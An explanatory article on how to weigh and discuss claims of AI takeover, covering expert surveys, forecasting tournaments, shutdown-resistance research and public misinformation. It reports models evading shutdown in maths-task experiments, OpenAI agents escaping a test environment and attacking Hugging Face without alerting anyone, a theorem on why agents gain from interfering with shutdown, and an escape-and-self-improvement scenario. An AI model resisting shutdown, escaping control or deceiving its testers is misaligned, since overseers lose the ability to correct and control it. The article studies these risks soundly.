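In February 2026, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which considers the risk of loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Writing before the incidents of the summer, the experts judged that existing systems were not capable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

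METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the company's case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

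Both judgments concern current systems. No test has shown how a system would behave if it could defeat its developers, and no researcher has reported an AI system trying to gain lasting control over people. Nobody has shown that the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic made after July will work on more capable models. The evidence doesn't support citing the Hugging Face breach as proof that takeover is coming, or METR's low estimate as proof that it isn't. METR's estimate depends on a limit to AI capability, and METR's own measurements show that limit moving every few months.

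## What forecasts and expert surveys show

Tests of existing AI systems can't yield a probability of takeover, so people who want one usually quote a survey of AI researchers or a forecasting tournament. A speaker can cite 10% to alarm an audience or 0.38% to calm it. Both figures come from serious research, but the people surveyed and the questions they answered were different.

### The survey of AI authors

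The figure for researchers usually comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts has repeated several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation did not mention risk, and the team offered $50 for taking part.

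Respondents saw one of three randomly assigned versions of the main question. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median, or middle, answer was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%. A minority of very high answers can greatly raise the mean without changing the median. For example, the answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% have this same median and mean.

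The second version asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. These answers should have been no higher than those to the first version, because anything that fits the second description also fits the first. Since the groups were random, the wording probably made the difference. People may find a disaster more believable when the question describes how it would happen. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the first question, and the median was again 5%.

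Aaron Scher of MIRI made a common claim when he told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the median view among the researchers surveyed was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. But 10% was the median for only one of the three versions, and "kills us all" leaves out disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She has some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other outcomes. Nearly all respondents also answered a question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is the closest match to Scher's condition that people keep building the technology. The median probability they gave for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was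 5%.

Newspapers had made a similar mistake with the lower number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scher could have made nearly the same point accurately by saying that 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power.

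Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that only about one in ten respondents claimed a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but for these people the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so their answers are closer to first impressions than to expert judgments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety concepts.

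Some of their other answers were inconsistent. Respondents expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they didn't expect an even chance that machines could do every job until 2116. The form of the question also changed their dates. Respondents asked when the chance of machines that could do every task would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied 34 years.

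AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The figures people now cite therefore reflect what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues also list surveys with different results. In a 2019 survey, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

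### The tournament of 2022

The 0.38% figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead). They gave estimates, explained them, argued in teams and revised them, and could earn money for persuading others.

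The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts'. These intervals are a measure of how uncertain each median is given the small number of participants, not how unsure individual forecasters were.

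Months of argument changed few minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from a general outlook on danger. The experts were not a random sample of their professions. A reader's comment under the announcement quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

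The table compares the tournament's medians with those of the AI Impacts survey.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
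| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% |

Estimates can depend more on the date asked about than on who answers. The AI experts' estimate for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', but the superforecasters' own estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity rises more than 200-fold between 2030 and 2100. The event matters too, since both groups thought the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 was several times more likely than extinction. None of these rows measures AI takeover itself. A takeover that left everyone alive would count as disempowerment in the survey but would not count in the tournament.

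The form of the answer can have an even larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) recounts a test in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers are so easily swayed, because someone who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but the result is still a reason not to treat small percentages as precise.

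How organisers choose respondents can also raise or lower the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard talk on the subject a question very like AI Impacts' basic one. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% band. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while 11 sceptics put it at 0.12%. The Institute recruited the two groups because they disagreed, so neither figure shows what forecasters in general believe.

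The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the 2026 round on catastrophic risk, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them about the death of more than a tenth of humanity from any cause and, separately, as a direct result of AI. Anyone quoting a figure should check which question it comes from, because the first includes wars and pandemics in which AI plays no part.

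### Who has earned trust

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions, covering 38 of the 172 questions. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

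The experts were more optimistic about AI than the superforecasters, but they too had considered the actual results unlikely. Language models reached scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to which experts had given a 21.4% chance and superforecasters 9.3%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. Neither group underestimated technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

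Forecasters have been revising their views, though perhaps not fast enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than experts did. The median forecast in both groups was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks about three and a half hours long 80% of the time. A model passed three hours in May, before the survey closed.

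It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters must be wrong about extinction too, but an estimate of extinction combines two judgments:

chance of extinction = chance that very powerful AI arrives in time × chance that it then kills everyone

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that very powerful AI will arrive and be fatal at 0.4%. One thinks there is a 2% chance that it will arrive and a 20% chance that it would then be fatal. The other thinks these chances are 40% and 1%. If both learn that very powerful AI is certain to arrive, the first must raise her estimate to 20%, but the second only to 1%. A poor record of forecasting AI progress is evidence against a forecaster's estimate of whether such AI will arrive, but it is very weak evidence about their estimate of whether it would be fatal.

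The superforecasters seem to have been more like the second forecaster. According to a passage of the tournament report quoted in another comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the Institute defines as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Someone who accepted that figure and still put the chance of extinction at 0.38% would be giving such AI, if it is built, less than a 0.5% chance of killing everyone by 2100. A critic of the superforecasters would need evidence other than benchmark scores to show that this last figure is too low.

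The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so a speaker can't dismiss either group's estimate by citing its record.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. One reason was that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The same rule would predict every year that AI will not take over, and it would be right every year unless a takeover happened.

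### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives dates, but most of the important ones are still to come. In the story, AI becomes better than any human at AI research by September 2027, and people probably lose their last chance of control that December. Events so far fit the story's general direction. METR, for example, found that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. But in Epoch AI's October test, models fell far short of people at inventing a training method, so a lot would have to change in less than a year for the September date to hold.

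AI 2027 had named 2027 only as the most likely year, or mode, and Pinker noted in November that the forecasters' median dates were "somewhat longer". The mode and median can be several years apart. For example, a forecaster might give 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 10% to each of the next three years, with the rest spread over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2031, the year the total passes 50%.

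That invented median happens to match the real one of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project, gives his median as about 2031. Critics who say that *AI 2027*'s authors have moved away from 2027 are right that Lifland's median is later, but 2027 was never the authors' median. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, respondents who expected very powerful AI soon predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it much later, so one year of results was little help in deciding whose dates to believe.

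If 2027 ends without superhuman AI researchers, the dates in AI 2027 will have been wrong, and anyone who presented them as a schedule should admit it. A forecaster who gave that year a 15% chance would lose little credibility, because she thought they probably wouldn't arrive then. The missed date also wouldn't refute her argument about what such systems would do. If the research milestones arrived on time, this would support the scenario's capability forecasts, but it wouldn't show that AI systems will deceive their developers and seize power as they do in its race ending.

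### Quoting a figure fairly

In September 2026, The Irish Times reported in a column that an Anthropic "whistleblower" had forecast a more than 10% chance of everyone being killed by 2030. The column ended by putting the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90%. It had combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years and implies no particular figure for 2030.

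Speakers could avoid most such errors by quoting a probability only with enough detail for the audience to understand what was being estimated. That detail includes who gave the estimate and when, what event they had in mind, by what date, on what condition, if any, and, for a group, whether the figure is a median or a mean. The survey result, for instance, fits into one sentence: "In 2023, the median AI researcher in a large survey put the chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording."

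Speakers who cite a figure from a study should also give the figure from that study that suits their argument less. For example, anyone who cites either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the 3% from AI experts in the same tournament should mention both. Averaging the two, or averaging either with Hubinger's 10%, would be worse than choosing one, because nobody made the resulting estimate. If there is no time for the details, it is better to say that informed people disagree widely about the risk than to give a bare number.

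## How to answer a technical audience

People who can follow the details, such as AI researchers, security engineers and policy analysts, want a reply they can check. A good responder restates the claim as strongly as the speaker did, identifies the disputed premise, gives evidence about it, and says what would change their own mind.

Restating the claim matters because "will it happen?" and "could it happen?" can have different answers that are both sound. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. Only one star is known, so 1/6 is a reasonable answer to how confident to be that a star will come up. The answer to whether a star could come up should also count the unseen faces, which gives 4/6. The numbers differ because of ignorance, which CSET considers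 the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk.

### Why experts disagree

A simple explanation for the disagreement is that many experts do not know the arguments. Severin Field examined this explanation in a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

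| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
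| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

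Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Even so, the ratings suggest that the more useful question to argue about with many engineers is whether people can always turn off a badly behaved system. The three groups differed a great deal on that question, but little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge.

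The answers also formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. People who expected AI to have self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. It therefore helps to ask what kind of system the other person has in mind. One respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

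Most respondents did not know the standard vocabulary. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey gives this limited support. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives, some respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

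Field then gave each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Some readers objected to a specific inference. One rejected extending trend lines because, by that logic, Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, the smallest length with a clear meaning in physics.

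Much longer contact did not lead the two sides to agree either. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts read background material, argued online and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's views.

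By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the way governments and the public had responded to AI, not anything a sceptic had told them. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap between these two groups.

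Small shifts in view are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A technical reply can likewise narrow a disagreement, even if nobody changes sides.

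The forecasters agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Such a sceptic already expects powerful AI, so she needs a reason to think that it would pursue harmful goals, that society would respond badly, or that killing everyone would be easy.

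The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people rely on theory because they are predicting a break with history and so have no precedent to cite. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Good evidence for one step will persuade a listener who thinks this way more than an outline of all six.

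### What would change someone's mind

The participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, ten times the original estimate.

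Anyone who names a crux can check it with a simple formula:

present estimate = (chance of yes × estimate if yes) + (chance of no × estimate if no)

For a sceptic with the group's median figures, the formula gives 0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × about 0.09%). A "yes" would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%, but she expects a "no", which would hardly change it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The formula can also be used to identify empty promises to be open-minded. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect a 20% chance of evidence that would take her to 1%, because that possibility alone would put her present estimate at 0.2% or more.

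Evidence that would change one group's estimates often would not change the other's. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 2%, but the sceptics' would stay the same. The sceptics gave more weight to new lethal technologies and to AI systems caught seeking power. A responder should therefore ask what the listener would count as evidence before presenting any.

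In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the disputed premises in almost 500 long interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke guests' arguments about AI into premises, and a third combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment, then compared optimists with pessimists to find root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

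In arguments about existential risk, reciting facts about current AI will often miss the dispute, which is more likely to be about cause and effect. Facts made up 39% of the premises in the study but only 19% of the root disagreements, and value judgments were also less common among the disagreements than among the premises. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% and 26%. It also helps to name unstated premises aloud, because about three-quarters of all the conclusions in the study relied on at least one. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how well the models had compared them.

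One of the pairs was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appeared in separate episodes. Andreessen called the idea that AI will destroy humanity untestable, and also contradictory because it requires a system that can destroy the world yet blindly follows a rule. Yudkowsky described a system that finds a security flaw, moves to a less guarded group of computers, leaves a decoy behind and improves itself unobserved until it can kill everyone. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether such arguments are testable and whether the escape story is coherent. The two men's forecasts differ because they disagree on these points, so exchanging probabilities would not have helped.

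Yudkowsky and Andreessen are each partly right. The early steps of Yudkowsky's story are testable, and OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Nobody has tested the later steps, and a detailed story can be tested only once its author says what result would count against it. Andreessen's charge of contradiction is weaker, because a system can be very good at pursuing a goal that people would think foolish.

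### One claim and three replies

Suppose that a speaker at a technical meeting says, "A superintelligent AI will resist shutdown, so we will lose control." This is a claim of near-certainty about what would happen if people built superintelligence, and it doesn't say whether they will. It depends on four premises:

1. The system has goals that it can achieve better by staying on.
2. Nothing else it cares about outweighs this, even when people ask it to stop and continuing would be catastrophic.
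3. Its resistance succeeds.
4. People cannot regain control afterwards.

Someone who thinks the claim **false** could attack premise 3, using reasons that Yann LeCun gave on the podcast:

> An AI system might resist human control, but it wouldn't win. Developers will build many weaker systems first and fix the problems they find in each. If one system goes rogue, people will have others to use against it. I would change my mind if one company's system became far more capable than the rest, or if AI systems that were supposed to monitor each other began hiding each other's misbehavior.

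Roman Yampolskiy gives the best counter-reply, which is that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but not from an existential catastrophe. If he is right, successful countermeasures to other technologies offer little reassurance. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human, which also casts doubt on whether AI systems would help. All of those agents ran on OpenAI's models, so a rival company's systems might have behaved differently, but LeCun's side needs evidence that they would.

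Someone who thinks the claim **unsupported** could attack premise 2:

> You have shown that staying on is useful for many goals, but not that a system would put it above all its other goals, including people's welfare, when staying on leads to catastrophe. Today's models mostly stop resisting when a shutdown request is clear. I would change my mind if models that plainly understood the request kept resisting it when the stakes were high.

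Thorstad (2026) takes this position in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. His evidence includes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers stated in the instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

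Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. That result is especially hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, because a system that valued its survival would have had more reason to resist.

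A proponent's strongest answer is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In a simplified version, an agent expects value *U* if it stays on and *P* if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance that someone presses it is *g*. Interfering lowers the chance to *f*:

gain from interfering = (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

Suppose an agent values staying on at 100 and being shut down at 20. If interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, the agent gains 0.4 × 80 = 32 in expected value. The gain is positive whenever the agent expects more value from staying on than from being shut down. This includes an agent that cares about human welfare, if it believes it can serve people better by continuing.

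The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An AI system might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. However, Cotra doubts that training can reliably produce such a preference in a system more capable than its trainers. Thorstad adds that the technical remedies proposed so far make models perform considerably worse, and a company in a race may not accept that loss in performance.

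Someone who thinks the claim **partly right** could accept premise 1 and deny that premise 3 is certain:

> You're right that a system with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown, and some models have tried to. But whether we lose control depends on whether the system can interfere with its shutdown controls and whether anyone notices in time, and people can still influence both. The evidence supports saying that AI may lead to a takeover, but not that it will. I would move towards "will" if more capable models kept defeating shutdown controls that engineers had built to withstand them.

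The responder concedes the most with this reply, and its weak point is that it relies on people. OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents might have attacked Hugging Face, and a system that ran hospitals or banks would be much harder to switch off than a system being tested. The responder can answer that companies can practise emergency shutdowns and measure how long they take, so people can start to resolve this part of the dispute before superintelligence exists.

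Both sides need to agree on what "resist" means. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines an incident that only technically qualifies. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further maths problems. Unless the two people say in advance whether that would count, the result could leave both of their views unchanged.

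### Replies that fail

Comparisons with science fiction fail because a technical proponent can accept them and still hold the takeover argument. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". But the takeover argument doesn't require consciousness. An idea's appearance in fiction doesn't count against it either, since novelists described journeys to the Moon long before anyone made one. Proponents who tell vivid stories can also alienate a technical audience. One of Field's respondents dismissed a warning as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

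Listing the errors of today's models also doesn't answer the claim, which is about future systems, and it is risky because developers may fix those errors within months. An error is good evidence against the claim only if it persists as models improve and a takeover would require the skill the models lack. Proponents make the reverse mistake when they list AI's achievements. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not.

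Appeals to authority do little because each side trusts different authorities. In the study, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the sceptics' median would not change. It would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, yet they disagree about the danger. Deferring to an expert makes sense for people who can't examine the argument, but those who can will ask for the expert's reasons, so a responder should give the reasons first.

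## How to answer a lay audience

People outside the field want to know whether a takeover claim should worry them, and most already have a view. They rarely want to go through the claim premise by premise.

### What people believe and picture

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's thread, Politico asked 2,064 American adults online whether AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds these three groups together, although "almost certain" and "a moderate risk" are very different beliefs. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that another 15% called the risk very small, 7% said there was none and 15% didn't know. A speaker who begins by proving that the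 risk isn't zero, or that doom isn't certain, is therefore telling most listeners what they already think.

People worry more about human misuse of AI and economic disruption than about takeover. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports these two concerns in the same order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters asked which worried them more leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

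Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, mixes fears about jobs with fears about killer robots. In an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says his main concern is losing his job, and he imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says he can't do anything to control what happens. If he asked whether robots will take over, a lecture on superintelligence might answer the wrong question, so it would help to ask him first, "Do you mean take over jobs, or take over everything?"

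The AP-NORC poll behind that story found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Concern about the speed of AI was already widespread before September's warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63%, in February. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

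Quoting an AI executive will do little to reassure a lay audience, because 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Dismissing the executives' warnings as marketing won't persuade most people either. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were a sales tactic, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

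### False claims and unresolved ones

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is the fullest study of how to correct public errors on this subject. Baum had little research on AI misinformation to draw on, so he used work on misinformation about climate change, vaccines and health care.

Baum separates clearly false claims from those still in dispute. "Nobody is trying to build general AI" was clearly false even in 2018, since a survey the year before had counted 45 projects trying to do so. His example of an unresolved dispute is whether testing would reveal that a system is unsafe, on which Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which a system learns to deceive its testers before they realise it is unsafe. Goertzel expects a "sordid stumble", in which a system reveals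 its faults while it is still too weak to hide them. Baum notes that each might be right about different systems.

The same split between false and unresolved claims is useful for takeover claims. "AI only does what people tell it to do" is false, as OpenAI's agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face. "Anthropic says everyone will be dead by 2030" is also false, because nobody at the company said that. "AI will take over" and "AI will never take over" are unresolved. Baum also counts the losing side of an unresolved dispute as misinformation, arguing that one side must be wrong. This stretches the word too far to be useful, because nobody yet knows which side to correct. A responder can correct a false claim, but should answer an unresolved one with reasons and admit that it is unresolved.

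### Why a correction doesn't erase the mistake

Baum thinks preventing misinformation is better than correcting it, because false information stays in memory even after people accept that it is false. His evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a fire. In the best-known version, which the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, an early report on a warehouse fire mentions oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one says the closet was empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still blamed the paint when they had to explain details such as the smoke.

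People relied on the paint as an explanation for the fire much less when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson. Similarly, answering a takeover claim with "There won't be a robot army" rejects the listener's picture of the danger without replacing it, so the picture is likely to come back. Answering "The worry is about software that people can't switch off" gives the listener a different picture.

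Baum also warned against simply saying "X is false", because some studies had found a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in the false claim. He thought older people and busy people were especially at risk. Later research has mostly not found a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none backfired. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, whose 22 authors include two psychologists Baum relied on, says fear of backfire is no reason to avoid correcting a falsehood. It recommends stating the fact, mentioning the myth once with a warning, explaining why it is wrong and then repeating the fact.

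This is close to what Baum calls refutational text, a detailed explanation of what is wrong, what is right and why. He considered it the most effective technique. He took the idea from science teaching, where students have to pay attention. He doubted it would work in a television interview, but he still thought long videos and articles were worth making for the people who would finish them.

### Baum's other strategies

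Later research has also complicated Baum's case for inoculation, which means telling people about a false claim, and perhaps about the motives of those who spread it, before they hear it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos about manipulative techniques, such as false choices, made viewers slightly better at spotting those techniques, including on YouTube. But Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2021 that labelling news headlines true or false worked best when people saw the label after the headline. A week later, those people judged the headlines more accurately than people who had seen the label beforehand. This weakens the assumption that a warning always works better than a correction, but it doesn't refute inoculation, because one-word labels are not explanations.

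Inoculation also suits clearly false claims better than unresolved ones. A teacher can warn a class that someone may pass off an old film clip as footage of a robot revolt. But if she warns them that people who talk about takeover have a financial motive, she teaches them to dismiss an argument before they have heard it.

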